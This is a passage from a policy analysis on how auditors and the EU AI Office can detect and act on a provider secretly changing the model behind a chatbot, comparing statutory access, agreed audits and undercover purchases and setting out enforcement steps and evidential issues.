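This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty over what caused an alarm. An auditor who suspends a finding has to show only that its conditions may no longer hold, whereas a regulator that accuses a provider of a swap has to show that the model changed and not just the hardware. The agreement can also require the company to prove that the conditions still hold. False alarms still matter, so an alarm should suspend the finding only until the auditor has tested new answers.

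The depth of an audit determines how far outsiders can trust its result. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely partly on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception only at the highest, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An audit done today with the provider's consent could therefore fail to detect that the provider deliberately showed its auditors one model and its customers another.

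The company can also refuse to renew the agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of their contracts and require AI companies to carry insurance for AI risks when they bid. A company that ended its audit would then lose business. The threat of that loss is a weaker guarantee than a legal duty but a stronger one than a promise.

### Comparing the three routes

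| Route | Independence from the provider | Durability | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory access | High, since the authority chooses the evaluator | High, because refusal risks a fine | Strong on weights and records, weaker on what customers receive |
| Agreed audit | Depends on who pays and who sets the terms | Lasts as long as the agreement | Strong on internal records if the company is honest |
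| Undercover purchase | High | Lasts until the provider recognises or closes the account | Strong on what customers receive, weak on the cause of a change |

Statutory access and undercover purchases complement each other. Undercover purchases show what customers receive, while the weights and deployment records obtained through statutory access can explain why it changed. In the EU, the AI Office comes closest to having both, because it can sample a developer's chatbot without warning and demand access to the model behind it.

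The AI Office may sample a chatbot to check compliance with the rules on AI systems, but few of those rules apply to most chatbots. The more relevant duties apply to the underlying model. Article 75a restricts the use of the evidence to the purposes of the AI Act. This seems to allow the AI Office to use the samples in a case about the model, but a company could object that it took them for the wrong purpose. The restriction also seems to prevent a consumer authority from using the same samples, so that authority should buy its own.

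### What an alarm could support in a proceeding

The legal steps open to the EU's AI Office require different amounts of proof, and an alarm is most useful in the early ones.

| Step | What the authority needs | What a confirmed alarm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A legal basis and a purpose | The endpoint and dates to ask about |
| Evaluation of a model | Insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate | A reason to doubt the developer's answers |
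| Investigation of an AI system | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Part of those grounds |
| Emergency measures before a case opens | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | Little, unless a behavioural test also shows danger |
| Fine on a model's developer | An intentional or negligent breach | Proof that the outputs changed |

A private auditor has none of these powers but can bring an alarm to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build AI systems on a model can report its developer and attach evidence. An auditor that doesn't build on the model would need to work with a company that does. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but they are not anonymous.

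The auditor should expect the provider's lawyers to challenge the statistics. Even if a confirmation test has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on each endpoint, running it on 189 unchanged endpoints could produce at least one false alarm with a probability of up to 17%. The case file should therefore list every endpoint tested, including those where the test found no change. Before monitoring starts, the auditor can also give a third party a cryptographic hash of the prompts, reference sample and threshold, which would prove that nobody chose them after seeing the answers.

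Under its implementing rules, the European Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach ends. Official steps such as an information request restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, so an auditor should keep the raw answers for at least that long.

Before any fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. It also receives the documents cited in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. If the documents include the auditor's prompts and the Commission doesn't remove them, the developer can recognise the monitor from then on. An auditor should therefore ask for the prompts to stay confidential and have a second set ready, with its own reference sample, before handing over the first.
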